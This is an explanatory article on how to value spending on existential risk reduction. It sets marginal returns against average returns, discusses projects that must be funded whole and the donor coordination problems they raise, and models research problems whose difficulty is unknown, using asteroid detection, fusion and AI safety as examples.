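# Marginal and All-or-Nothing Value in Spending on Existential Risk Reduction

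## What marginal, average and total value mean for spending on existential risk

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Discussions of it usually concern nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Private donors, charitable foundations and governments pay for work meant to lower it, such as telescope surveys, vaccine research, arms inspection and AI safety research. None of them can buy complete safety, so each has to judge how much a given sum achieves. The answer can differ greatly depending on whether the sum is all the money spent on a problem so far or only the next payment.

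### Risk and its units

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with extinction. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) test this definition on a story in which a totalitarian regime takes over the earth and rules for thousands of years with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano erupts and kills everyone. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, although most of the damage happened much earlier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition also covers the regime, because it includes any permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which also covers a regime from which escape is unlikely but possible. They still recommend the plainer phrase "extinction risk" wherever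 it is adequate.

The definition of existential catastrophe matters to funders because work against permanent dictatorship has almost no value if only extinction counts. Funders also need to distinguish existential catastrophes from disasters that humanity would survive. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. He put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, fifty times as high. A treaty that prevented one in a hundred such wars would lower the chance of war by 0.05 percentage points but, if those wars were typical, would lower existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points.

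A basis point, one hundredth of a percentage point, is a convenient unit for small changes in risk. A fall in risk from 10% to 9% is an absolute reduction of 100 basis points and a relative reduction of one tenth. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which defends the view that effects on the far future matter most, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use an estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk of an extinction-level pandemic this century by a relative 1%. They put that risk at about 1 in 22,000, so the absolute reduction is less than one two-hundredth of a basis point. If they had started from Ord's estimate of about 3% for engineered pandemics, the same relative reduction would have been 3 basis points, over 600 times as large for the same money.

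All such figures are expected values, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge set of worlds that resemble ours but differ wherever we are uncertain, with each possibility appearing as often as the evidence suggests it is likely. A policy that lowers the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points averts one in one world out of a thousand and none in the rest. On their figures, such a policy saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, which is an average across all the worlds and need not match the number saved in any one of them.

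### One programme, three measures

A response curve relates total spending on a risk to the level of that risk. Suppose a programme spends $1 billion and reduces existential risk from 10% to 9%. The invented figures below divide the money into portions, in the order the programme spent them.

| Portion of spending | Basis points bought | Risk afterwards | Price per basis point in this portion | Average price so far |
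|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $200 million | 40 | 9.60% | $5 million | $5 million |
| Next $300 million | 36 | 9.24% | $8.3 million | $6.6 million |
| Next $400 million | 22 | 9.02% | $18.2 million | $9.2 million |
| Last $100 million | 2 | 9.00% | $50 million | $10 million |

The programme's total value is 100 basis points, bought at an average price of $10 million each. Its marginal price, meaning the price of the most recent or next basis point, is around $50 million. A donor who relies on the average would expect another $50 million to buy five basis points, but it would buy one at best.

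Asteroid detection is a real example of the same gap. NASA began its Spaceguard Survey in the 1990s, and by 2012 had spent $71 million and tracked over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. On Greaves and MacAskill's main assumption, that the future will hold 10<sup>24</sup> people in expectation, each $100 saved an average of 500 million future lives. Finding any remaining asteroids of more than 10 kilometres with near-certainty would cost up to $1.2 billion more, and each $100 of that would save an average of 300,000, about 1,700 times fewer. Most of the drop is because the survey itself lowered the estimated chance of an impact that large in the next century from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150 million. The 300,000 figure is an average over the whole $1.2 billion, so the first few million dollars might do better.

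Comparisons like this one are easy to get wrong. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry 2021) estimates that past detection cost about $18,000 per expected life and that further detection would cost just under $1,800. These figures aren't comparable, because the first includes a 1% chance that a large impact would cause extinction and a 1-in-20 chance that a warning would avert the harm, while the second leaves both out. With both included, further detection costs about $3.6 million per expected life, some 200 times as much as past detection.

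### Four shapes of response curve

When the curve relating spending to risk reduction is straight, every dollar buys the same reduction, so the average and marginal prices are equal. Few real programmes stay on a straight line as spending grows, but a small stretch of almost any smooth curve is close to straight, so a donor whose gift covers only that stretch can treat it as straight.

A flattening curve, like the one in the table, starts steep and then levels off. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) gives the usual reason: organisations that take their best opportunities first have worse ones left. One common version is logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending buys the same benefit. The foundation Open Philanthropy has described this as its default way of thinking about its own grants, according to the essay *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities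 Imply Isoelastic Utility*. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested another version when he offered the intuition, about one range of spending, that ten times the money might accomplish only about twice as much. If that held at every scale, benefit would grow as spending raised to the power 0.3, because 10<sup>0.3</sup> is about 2. The slope of such a curve is always 0.3 times the average return, so the marginal price is about 3.3 times the average price. If the average were $10 million per basis point, the next basis point would cost about $33 million.

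An S-shaped curve starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares it to mining a deep gold deposit, where early effort goes into digging down, later effort brings up the easy gold, and the last of it is hard to reach. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours thinks young charities are often on the lower part of such a curve. Its piece *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* argues partly that fundraising works so poorly in the non-profit world that a good charity may never raise enough to reach the flat part.

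The fourth shape is a single step. Risk stays constant until spending reaches some minimum, drops at once, and then stays constant at the lower level. A campaign for one side of a yes-or-no decision can have this shape, as can equipment that is useless until complete.

The Centre for Effective Altruism distinguishes the true curve of returns, which nobody can observe, from the expected curve, which averages over everything a funder does not know. True returns may well rise over some stretches, as they do with steps and S-shapes, while expected returns mostly diminish, since a funder who is unsure where a step lies has some chance of crossing it with every dollar. This defence of assuming diminishing returns depends on how the uncertainty is spread. Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* treats diminishing returns as a methodological assumption open to challenge, especially for attempts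 to change large institutions, and the assumption should be justified each time someone relies on it.

### When the next dollar is a good guide

If every available project has diminishing returns, donors get the best result by putting each dollar where it buys the most risk reduction at the time, and switching when another project would buy more. Any other division of the money would include a dollar that could buy more elsewhere, so moving that dollar would improve the result. Donors can follow this rule without planning for later dollars, and those who follow it separately do about as well as those who coordinate.

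Suppose a project lowers risk by 20 basis points once it has $100 million, and by nothing before that. It has raised $90 million. Another $5 million on its own achieves nothing, so under the rule that money should go elsewhere. But $10 million buys all 20 basis points at $500,000 each, a tenth of the project's average cost per basis point. The measured marginal value therefore depends on the size of the donation. *Concave and convex altruism* likens the rule to climbing a mountain by always taking the steepest step, which can leave the climber stuck on a foothill. Choosing among such projects requires comparing whole bundles of spending.

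### Three deciders

A small donor rarely moves far along any curve, so they can take the current slope as given. They need to know what an extra gift will pay for, given what others have already funded. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, tried to answer this in August 2023 in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* It warned that donors may wrongly assume their money supports a charity's average work, or its best. It then listed invented but representative grants for different six-month budgets. With only $100,000, the fund might pay $40,000 for four months of a key contractor's time at a leading AI safety institution. With $10 million, it would go far enough down its list to give a student $2,000 in travel money to present a paper that the fund's managers did not think especially important. The fund had about $1 million in reserves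 and promises, so a new donor was paying for work between those extremes. Its managers had ranked the applications by score before adding up the costs, which guaranteed that scores would fall down the list, and the scores were imprecise except near the cut-off. Near a step in the curve, however, a small donor's gift may be worth making only if enough other people give too.

A large foundation changes the slope by spending, so it must decide how much to pay for the last basis point of risk reduction it buys. It can then apply that price to very different risks. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), a question on the same forum, applies this reasoning to asteroids. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids this century at about 1 in 1,000,000, a hundredth of a basis point, so a foundation should spend no more on eliminating it than 1% of what it would pay for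 a full basis point. One participant's friend had estimated the price of a basis point by dividing all the available funds by all the remaining risk, then adjusted this average because marginal projects achieve less.

Governments weigh safety against everything else their citizens want. Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package for the United States that would cost under $400 billion and lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value each American life saved in expectation at $7 million, the low end of the range the US Department of Transportation uses, and discount the benefit at 7% a year for ten years. This gives a benefit of $646 billion, so the package as a whole is worth its cost, but part of it might not be. If the last $100 billion bought only a tenth of the reduction, that portion would be worth $65 billion, and the government would do better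 to leave it out. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, and at five times the benefit even this portion would be worth its cost.

### Value, price and budget

People who put a dollar figure on existential risk may be answering different questions. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), which models extinction only, illustrates this with headphones. Good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to NunoSempere in better work and mental health, and he would have paid that if necessary, but excellent ones cost less than $500. The value of a thing is the most that anyone should pay when there is no alternative, but it is a poor guide to what to pay when there is one. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy once cited a value of $200 trillion for saving the world, or $20 billion per basis point. As NunoSempere reads it, that figure is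 a threshold for deciding when reducing existential risk beats giving to global health. A donor already committed to reducing existential risk should look for ways to do so at a small fraction of $20 billion per basis point.

At 500 million expected lives saved per $100, the asteroid survey looks like one of the best purchases in history. Yet Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that it reduced extinction risk at a cost of about $20 trillion per basis point, because the risk was so small to begin with. Anyone who accepts their estimate of the future's size should be even more impressed by a project that reduces extinction risk by a basis point for $1 billion.

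The right budget depends on the whole curve and on what else the money could do. If a basis point is worth $20 billion to the funder, every portion of the $1 billion programme in the table is worth far more than it costs. But if the funder can buy basis points elsewhere for $20 million each, it should stop at $900 million, because the last portion costs $50 million per basis point. If the price elsewhere is $9 million, it should stop at $500 million, and if the price is $60 million, it should fund the whole programme. The Centre for Effective Altruism calls the difference between current funding and this stopping point a relative funding gap, which changes as the alternatives change.

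A strong case for spending the next dollar on existential risk reduction does not establish how much to spend in total. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) note that the standard case for longtermism rests on the present marginal value of reducing a few risks, and they treat how many resources it can justify as a separate question. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge this limit in their own argument. They are not sure it would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best long-term projects.

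## Choosing among projects that must be funded whole

A satellite or a vaccine plant doesn't work if it is only partly built, so it has to be funded whole. A funder who knows what each project costs can choose among them by comparing combinations of fully funded projects. Open research problems need a different method because nobody knows in advance what they will cost.

### Three projects and one budget

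Suppose a foundation has three options. Project A costs $100 million and lowers existential risk by 30 basis points. Project B costs $60 million and lowers it by 24 basis points. Neither lowers risk at all unless it is fully funded. Project C can use any amount of money and lowers risk by 0.1 basis points per $1 million. Assume that the benefits add up, although large projects can change one another's value.

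Each $1 million spent on B reduces risk by 0.4 basis points, compared with 0.3 for A and 0.1 for C. A foundation that ranks projects by risk reduction per dollar funds B first, then A if it can still afford it, and puts whatever remains into C.

| Budget | Result of ranking | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| $59 million | C alone: 5.9 basis points | C alone: 5.9 |
| $60 million | B: 24 | B: 24 |
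| $100 million | B and C: 28 | A: 30 |
| $159 million | B and C: 33.9 | A and C: 35.9 |
| $160 million | B and A: 54 | A and B: 54 |

A foundation with $100 million that funds projects in order of efficiency spends $60 million on B. The remaining $40 million is too little for A, so it goes to C and buys only 4 basis points. The foundation would do better to skip B and fund A alone. With $159 million, the best choice is A plus C, but one million more would fund A and B together. That extra million adds 18.1 basis points, as much as $181 million would buy in project C. A foundation with $159 million should therefore try hard to find the missing million by borrowing, waiting or approaching a partner before it settles for A and C.

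Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, after a hiker who wants to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Packing items in order of value per kilogram works if the hiker can cut the last item to fit. Similarly, if the foundation could buy 40% of A for 40% of its benefit, ranking projects by benefit per dollar would give 36 basis points for $100 million, the most it could get. When projects must be funded whole, ranking can leave part of the budget unspent.

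A foundation with a handful of all-or-nothing projects can list every combination. Twenty projects allow about a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly. A shortcut for longer lists is to add projects one at a time. For every possible budget, the foundation compares the best result without the new project to the best result from funding it and spending the remaining money on the earlier projects, then keeps the better option.

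With $100 million, the foundation could not have chosen correctly by setting a cut-off price. A costs $3.3 million per basis point and B costs $2.5 million, so any cut-off high enough to admit A also admits B, and the foundation cannot afford both. A single cut-off works when there are many projects and each is small relative to the budget, because ranking falls short of the best selection by less than the benefit of one project. If no project costs more than 1% of the budget, the foundation loses at most about 1% of the benefit by funding everything below a set price until the money runs out.

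### A small gift to a large project

Suppose that project A has no single backer, and a donor considers giving it $1 million. If other donors will give only $50 million in total, the gift achieves nothing. If they will give exactly $99 million, the gift delivers all 30 basis points. If they will give $120 million anyway, the gift achieves nothing unless A has a good use for the surplus.

Donors seldom know how much others will give. If the others' total is equally likely to be anywhere from $50 million to $150 million, a $1 million gift to A has a 1 in 100 chance of being decisive, because it is decisive only when that total is between $99 million and $100 million. A 1 in 100 chance of 30 basis points is worth 0.3 basis points, the same as A's average per $1 million. The same gift to C would buy 0.1 basis points, so A is the better choice as long as the chance of being decisive is above 1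 in 300.

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends this kind of averaging with the example of a supermarket butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a shopper who has no idea how many other people will buy a chicken that day has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25, or one chicken in expectation. Kagan argues that the crate size doesn't matter, because a larger crate lowers the chance of triggering an order and raises the size of the order by the same factor. He adds that the sequence of purchases doesn't matter either. If the day's total is exactly 50, the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer without any one of the buyers, whereas if it is 67, no single buyer affected the number of crates. In the same way, if project A raises exactly $100 million, every donor to it was decisive.

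Kagan allows an exception for people with special information. A shopper who knows that 66 other people will buy chickens also knows that a 67th purchase will make no difference. Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this exception covers many real cases. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. On Kagan's reasoning, the expected effect of buying a shirt is that Richard prints about one more. But anyone who knows his sales record can see that the chance of being the 18,001st buyer is far below 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect is close to zero. Budolfson thinks supply chains contain similar buffers, such as unsold meat that goes to dog food. A buffer doesn't have to be large to have this effect, as long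 as people can rely on it.

Brian Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers move thresholds but don't remove them. To conclude that a purchase has almost no expected effect, a shopper would need to know roughly where the thresholds are and how much other people will buy. Budolfson's T-shirt story specifies both, but nobody knows them for the world chicken trade, where even industry experts could not say how many sales it takes to change long-run production. Hedden therefore thinks the average effect is usually about right as an estimate of the expected effect of buying a chicken, but he concedes that no argument can establish this without evidence about the particular case. He treats elections differently because voters can use polls to estimate how far they are from the threshold.

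The averaging argument is also weaker for Project A than for the butcher's shop because Project A has only one threshold. The butcher reaches a new threshold every 25 chickens, so a shopper who is unsure of the total over a wide range always has about a 1 in 25 chance of hitting one. For Project A, the expected value of a gift depends on how widely the donor's uncertainty about the others' total spreads around the threshold. If that total is equally likely to lie anywhere from $80 million to $120 million, the $1 million gift is worth 0.75 basis points, two and a half times the average. If the range runs from zero to $200 million, the gift is worth only half the average.

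A forecast can matter even more. Suppose the donor expects the others to give about $80 million, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of $10 million. The gift is then worth about 0.18 basis points, still more than C offers. If the donor expects $60 million with the same spread, the gift is worth about 0.0005 basis points, roughly 1/200 of what C offers. Organisers of a large campaign often publish the target and the running total, so donors are more like Richard's customers than Kagan's shopper. Donors should use those figures to estimate their chance of being decisive, and use the average only when they have nothing better.

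People may be too pessimistic when they make such estimates. Lewis, Srna and colleagues (2024), in *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems*, report results suggesting that people underestimate what one person contributes to solving a collective problem. People often considered collective action worthwhile but not individual action, even when the expected ratio of costs to benefits was the same.

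Some philosophers look for reasons to contribute that do not depend on making a difference, such as fairness or taking part in a good cause. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, accept that such reasons may exist but argue that their strength should be proportional to the expected benefit. Otherwise, the reasons would not help anyone choose among several causes. The paper uses a case from the philosopher Julia Nefsky, in which three people want to feed two starving hikers from a vending machine that sells $4 granola bars and gives no change. One has a $5 bill, one has a $10 bill and one has a quarter. The two bills buy three bars with or without the quarter, so the third person has little reason to add it. Similarly, a donor to project A has little reason to give if they know that the total will end far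 from $100 million.

Budolfson's objection also has less force against groups than it may seem to. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that the best reasons for an individual not to bother are usually equally good reasons for the group not to bother. Suppose A still needs $50 million and the only interested donors have $10 million between them. Then no one should give, either separately or together. The verdicts for the individual and the group differ if fifty donors have $1 million each and each expects the others to keep their money. Each is right that a lone gift would be wasted, yet together they could buy 30 basis points for $50 million.

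### Pledges, matching and lead funders

Economists have studied the fifty donors' problem as one of threshold, or discrete, public goods, which benefit everyone once enough people have paid. *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) models a group in which each member decides whether to make a fixed contribution, and the group gets the good if enough of them do. One equilibrium, meaning a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice, has exactly the required number of people contributing. But when the good needs more than one contributor and there are no refunds, nobody contributing is also an equilibrium, since one person alone cannot reach the threshold.

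Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, study what happens when the members have no way to agree on who should pay. Everyone then contributes with the same probability *p*. If the group has *n* members and needs *k* contributions, the chance that any one member is decisive is the chance that exactly *k* − 1 of the others contribute:

(*n* − 1)! / [(*k* − 1)! (*n* − *k*)!] × *p*<sup>*k*−1</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>

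Members are willing to choose at random whether to contribute only if the probability that their contribution is decisive equals the cost of contributing divided by the benefit of the good to each member. Suppose four people need two contributions, each costing a fifth of the benefit. In the best equilibrium of this kind, each person contributes with a probability of about 69%, and the group gets the good about 91% of the time. With ten people and the same costs, each contributes with a probability of about 27%, and the group gets the good about 79% of the time. Nöldeke and Peña prove that, for a fixed threshold, a larger group does worse even in its best equilibrium of this kind. The model assumes that people weigh only their own benefit against their own cost. Donors who care about everyone's survival would find the cost comparatively small, but they could still all hold back if each expected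 the rest to.

Conditional pledges remove much of the risk. Suppose the donor promises $1 million to A only if the total reaches $100 million. On the even spread from $50 million to $150 million, the campaign fails 49% of the time even with the donor's pledge. When it fails, the donor gets the money back and can give it to C, which raises the expected benefit from 0.3 to about 0.35 basis points. The pledge still ties up the money while the campaign runs.

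The greater advantage of a refund is that it changes what other people are willing to risk. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analyse a game in which people give any amount and get it back if the total falls short of a target. After ruling out choices that are never better than some alternative, and outcomes that would not survive small mistakes, they find that every remaining equilibrium is efficient, meaning that the group gets the good whenever it is worth its cost. The all-or-nothing threshold helps because, when the total only just reaches the target, a donor who holds back one dollar loses the entire project, whereas holding back a dollar from a divisible project shrinks it by only a dollar's worth.

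Bagnoli and Lipman assume that everyone knows what the project costs and how much each person values it, which they call a very strong assumption. In the simplest case, their result still holds under small departures from this assumption. Under larger ones, people may pledge less and accept a higher chance of failure. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* finds that groups also often provide too little when the cost is uncertain.

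The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed adding a bonus to the refund. Kling's *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods* quotes his example of a project that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. An organiser asks each of them for $80 and promises that if too few agree, those who did will get their money back plus a bonus. Suppose the bonus is $5 and all ten must agree. Each person then gains $20 by agreeing if the other nine do too, $5 by agreeing if they don't, and nothing by refusing, so everyone has a reason to agree. The organiser risks paying bonuses for a project that never happens.

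In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (2002), List and Lucking-Reiley tested early lead gifts and refunds in a real campaign at the University of Central Florida. They wrote to 3,000 households in six groups of 500, asking each group to help buy a $3,000 computer for a new research centre. They told each group that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price, and they promised half the groups a refund if the group missed its target. The two groups that started with 10% gave $581 in total. The two that started with 67% gave $3,260 and were the only groups to reach their targets. Refunds raised giving by only about a fifth, by increasing the size of gifts rather than the number of donors.

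However, the lead money came to $3,400 more in the two 67% groups than in the two 10% groups and drew only $2,679 more in gifts, or about 79 cents for each extra dollar. A large lead gift also brings the target closer and may persuade people that the project is good, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects. *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations* lists signals of quality and expected imitation among the usual explanations for the effect of public lead gifts. Gifts averaging about $30 for a university computer are weak evidence about how donors of $1 million would behave.

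A lead funder can also match new donors' gifts. If it matches them dollar for dollar, a $1 million gift raises A's total by $2 million. In the even spread, this doubles the gift's chance of being decisive and raises its expected value to 0.6 basis points. But if the lead funder would have given A the same sum anyway, matching doesn't increase the gift's expected value.

A promise to cover a shortfall can be cheaper still. Suppose a foundation promises to make up whatever A lacks, up to $20 million. Under the even spread, other people give between $80 million and $100 million 20% of the time. The promise gets the project funded in those cases, so it lowers risk by 6 basis points in expectation. The foundation pays $10 million on average in those cases and nothing in the others, so its expected cost is $2 million, or about $330,000 per basis point, a tenth of A's average price. However, the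 foundation must keep $20 million available throughout the campaign, and the savings disappear if other donors learn of the promise and give less because of it. It can limit that danger by paying only once the others have reached $80 million, or avoid it by paying for all of A itself.

### A telescope and its catalogue

Asteroid detection includes both divisible projects and projects that must be funded whole. A little more money for existing ground telescopes buys a few more observing nights and a few more discoveries. A space telescope finds nothing unless its funding covers the instrument, the spacecraft and the launch. In December 2022 NASA committed to a development cost of $1.2 billion for one such telescope, NEO Surveyor, which is meant to help find at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids 140 metres or more across. NASA estimated that there were about 25,000 of these, and astronomers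 had found fewer than half at the time.

Once the telescope is working, its catalogue grows gradually. Surveys tend to find the bright asteroids and those that often come near the earth first. Suppose a catalogue starts 45% complete and the telescope finds a fifth of the missing asteroids each year. The first year adds 11 percentage points and the eighth adds 2.3, bringing the catalogue to about 91% complete. If every year of operation costs the same, each discovery in the eighth year costs nearly five times as much as one in the first.

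Building the telescope and running it for another year are therefore separate decisions. Before construction, NASA has to compare the full cost with everything the telescope will find over its lifetime. After launch, the construction money is already spent, so another year is worth funding if its discoveries justify its operating cost. The same reasoning applies during construction. If $1 billion has been spent and costs are on track, the last $200 million buys the whole telescope, so a review at that stage will almost always favour finishing.

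The telescope is a very expensive way to reduce existential risk. Even if NEO Surveyor eliminated all the existential risk that Ord attributes to asteroids, a hundredth of a basis point, development alone would cost $120 billion per basis point, six times the $20 billion implied by the valuation Cotra cited. An asteroid 140 metres across could devastate a region but would not end humanity, and the case for the telescope rests mainly on preventing disasters of that size.

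## Estimating the value of extra effort when the required total is unknown

NASA could estimate the price of its asteroid telescope before building it, but nobody can do this for an unanswered research question, such as how to make fusion power cheap or how to make sure that a highly capable AI system does what its makers intend. Work on such a problem may still have value only when someone solves it. But a funder who doesn't know the problem's difficulty, meaning the total effort it will take, can't tell whether the next payment will be the one that leads to a solution.

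When the required total is unknown, the curve of expected value against spending is smoother than the true curve. If a problem is equally likely to need $200 million, $2 billion or $20 billion, the expected curve has a step at each of these totals, each a third as high as the single step in the true curve. With more possible totals, the steps become smaller and closer together until the curve is smooth.

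### Not knowing the order of magnitude

Owen Cotton-Barratt described a simple version of this curve in 2014, in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He meant it for one-off problems that don't resemble anything of known difficulty, mostly in research but perhaps also in political lobbying. Proofreading a long book doesn't qualify, because timing a few pages is enough to estimate the rest. As a rough test of whether a problem qualifies, he suggests that no tenfold range of difficulty should seem more than 30% likely to contain the true difficulty.

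Someone this uncertain has little reason to think that the difficulty is likelier to lie between $1 billion and $2 billion than between $2 billion and $4 billion. The model therefore spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of the difficulty, from the lowest plausible total, *x*, to the highest, *y*. The whole range has a width of ln(*y*/*x*), and total spending of *z* covers ln(*z*/*x*) of it, so:

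chance of success by *z* = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Each doubling of the total adds the same chance. The slope of this curve is the chance that one more dollar solves the problem:

marginal chance = 1 / (*z* ln(*y*/*x*))

This halves whenever total spending doubles. A larger gift that raises the total from *z*<sub>0</sub> to *z*<sub>1</sub> adds ln(*z*<sub>1</sub>/*z*<sub>0</sub>) / ln(*y*/*x*).

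For example, a donor might add $100 million to the $1 billion that other funders will spend on a problem. Solving it would take between $100 million and $100 billion in total. Each tenfold range holds a third of the probability, so this case only just fails Cotton-Barratt's test. The gift raises the chance of success by ln(1.1)/ln(1,000), or 0.095/6.9, which is about 1.4 percentage points. The table compares this case with two others. Its last column assumes that a solution would lower existential risk by 100 basis points.

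| What the donor believes | Chance that the others' $1 billion is enough | Added by $100 million | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty is $100 million to $100 billion | 33% | 1.4 points | $72 million |
| Difficulty is $500 million to $2 billion | 50% | 6.9 points | $15 million |
| As in the first row, but the $1 billion is already spent and has failed | 0% | 2.1 points | $48 million |

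The second donor gets five times as much for the same money because the probability is concentrated in a much narrower range around the others' total. A donor who could buy basis points elsewhere for $20 million each would give only in the second case.

The estimate depends much more on how much the others will spend than on the upper limit. If the upper limit were $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the first donor's gift would still add 1.0 points. If the others were going to spend $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the gift would add only 0.14.

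### Learning from failure

In the table's third row, failure has ruled out every difficulty up to $1 billion. The donor removes those difficulties from the range and rescales the rest, which changes the marginal chance to 1 / (*z* ln(*y*/*z*)). The next $100 million covers the same slice of the range as before, but that slice is now a larger share of what remains. However, the problem now looks harder, because the chance of solving it for $10 billion or less has fallen from two thirds before any work began to one half.

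Another option is a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. After *z* dollars without success, the chance that the next dollar solves the problem is α/*z*, where α describes how quickly success tends to come. Few people have an intuition about α, but it can be estimated from the chance of success before total spending grows tenfold. An even chance implies an α of about 0.3. After $1 billion of failure, another $100 million then adds 2.8 percentage points to the chance of success. The log-uniform model with a limit of $100 billion also gives an even chance of success within a tenfold increase, but the same $100 million adds only 2.1 points. The Pareto model assigns more probability to success soon, and it leaves a 25% chance that the required total exceeds $100 billion.

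Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen used a Pareto distribution to predict when people will have a clear idea of how much progress remains before artificial general intelligence. In *New Paper*, which announced their work, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pointed out that a Pareto distribution favours short-term strategies much more than a less skewed distribution with the same median would.

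Both models assume that the only information available is that nobody has succeeded yet. Researchers usually know more. For example, Cotton-Barratt points out that anyone working on fusion can see that an extra $100 spent today has almost no chance of solving it today. Early money can still matter because it lets later work start from a more advanced point.

### Best guesses

Suppose a campaigner's best guess is that a problem will take $1.05 billion to solve, and others will contribute $1 billion. An extra $100 million then seems certain to make the difference. Fin Moorhouse, writing as finm (2024) in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, warns against this reasoning. If the difficulty could be anywhere from $100 million to $100 billion, the gift is worth about one seventieth of what the campaigner thinks. Moorhouse doubts that many people make the mistake so openly, but hears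 something like it in appeals to join one last push on a problem that the world is not on track to solve. Moorhouse recommends "moderate fatalism", which means that contributors should expect that they probably won't make the difference, and contribute anyway if the small chance justifies the effort.

Cotton-Barratt replied that a best guess can also make a contribution look less valuable than it is, and Moorhouse agreed. If the campaigner had guessed $3 billion, the gift would have seemed useless because $1.1 billion would not be nearly enough, but it would still have added 1.4 points. A best guess overrates the gift only if it falls inside the small interval that the gift covers. It usually won't, so a funder who relies on best guesses will turn down many worthwhile projects and greatly overrate a few.

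### Sooner, or not at all

Cotton-Barratt also replied that extra effort often changes when people solve a problem, not whether they do. Moorhouse's model does not include time, and Moorhouse explained that "solving" in the model means solving by some date.

If the problem will be solved eventually, extra money reduces risk by bringing the solution forward. Suppose other funders spend a steady $500 million a year, and humanity faces an existential risk of 10 basis points every year until someone solves the problem. An extra $100 million brings the solution forward by a fifth of a year, which avoids about 2 basis points of risk at $50 million per basis point. With steady spending, this is true whether the problem needs $2 billion or $20 billion in total. The extra money also saves the other funders $100 million, which they can spend on something else.

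In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt combines this reasoning with the log-uniform model. If others' spending grows at a constant rate and doesn't react to the gift, the value of an extra dollar is roughly:

*p* × *B* / (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*))

*B* is the yearly benefit of having a solution, *R* is current yearly spending, and *p* is the chance of success before the total reaches *y*. His example is fusion, where he assumes spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1 trillion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level. Each extra dollar is then worth about $22. He expects the model's assumptions to make such results wrong by at most a factor of two or three in most cases, though his inputs for fusion were rough guesses.

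He also asks how much a sole funder should spend before waiting makes sense. Waiting a year earns interest on each unspent dollar but may delay the solution by a year. If the real interest rate is 3% and there is a 50% chance of success before the total spent grows a thousandfold, the expected gains from waiting and spending now are equal when that total is about twice the yearly benefit of a solution.

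This changes if a dangerous technology will arrive on a known date. A solution that comes a month late is then worth nothing, and Moorhouse's calculation is right. But few such dates are known. If the technology is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 20 years, finishing a year earlier within that period raises the chance of being in time by 5 percentage points. Spending $100 million, which brings the solution forward by a fifth of a year, therefore raises the chance by 1 point. Uncertainty about the deadline smooths the curve in the same way as uncertainty about the difficulty.

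### Where the model breaks down

Because some problems have no solution, Cotton-Barratt suggests, in the discussion below his first essay, multiplying the estimated value of extra effort by the chance that the problem is soluble. If that chance is 50%, the 1.4 points in the first row of the table become 0.7. The chance has to be kept up to date, because failure is also evidence that the problem has no solution. Someone who started at 50% should lower the estimate to 40% after the first $1 billion fails, and the next $100 million is then worth 0.8 points instead of 2.1.

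Cotton-Barratt describes exceptions to the log-uniform model in which people already know some of the costs. If any solution will need $5 billion of routine testing, spending less than that can't succeed, and the total required may well be only a little higher. If a slow method is sure to work for $50 billion and there is some hope of a quicker one, the expected curve rises gently and then jumps at $50 billion.

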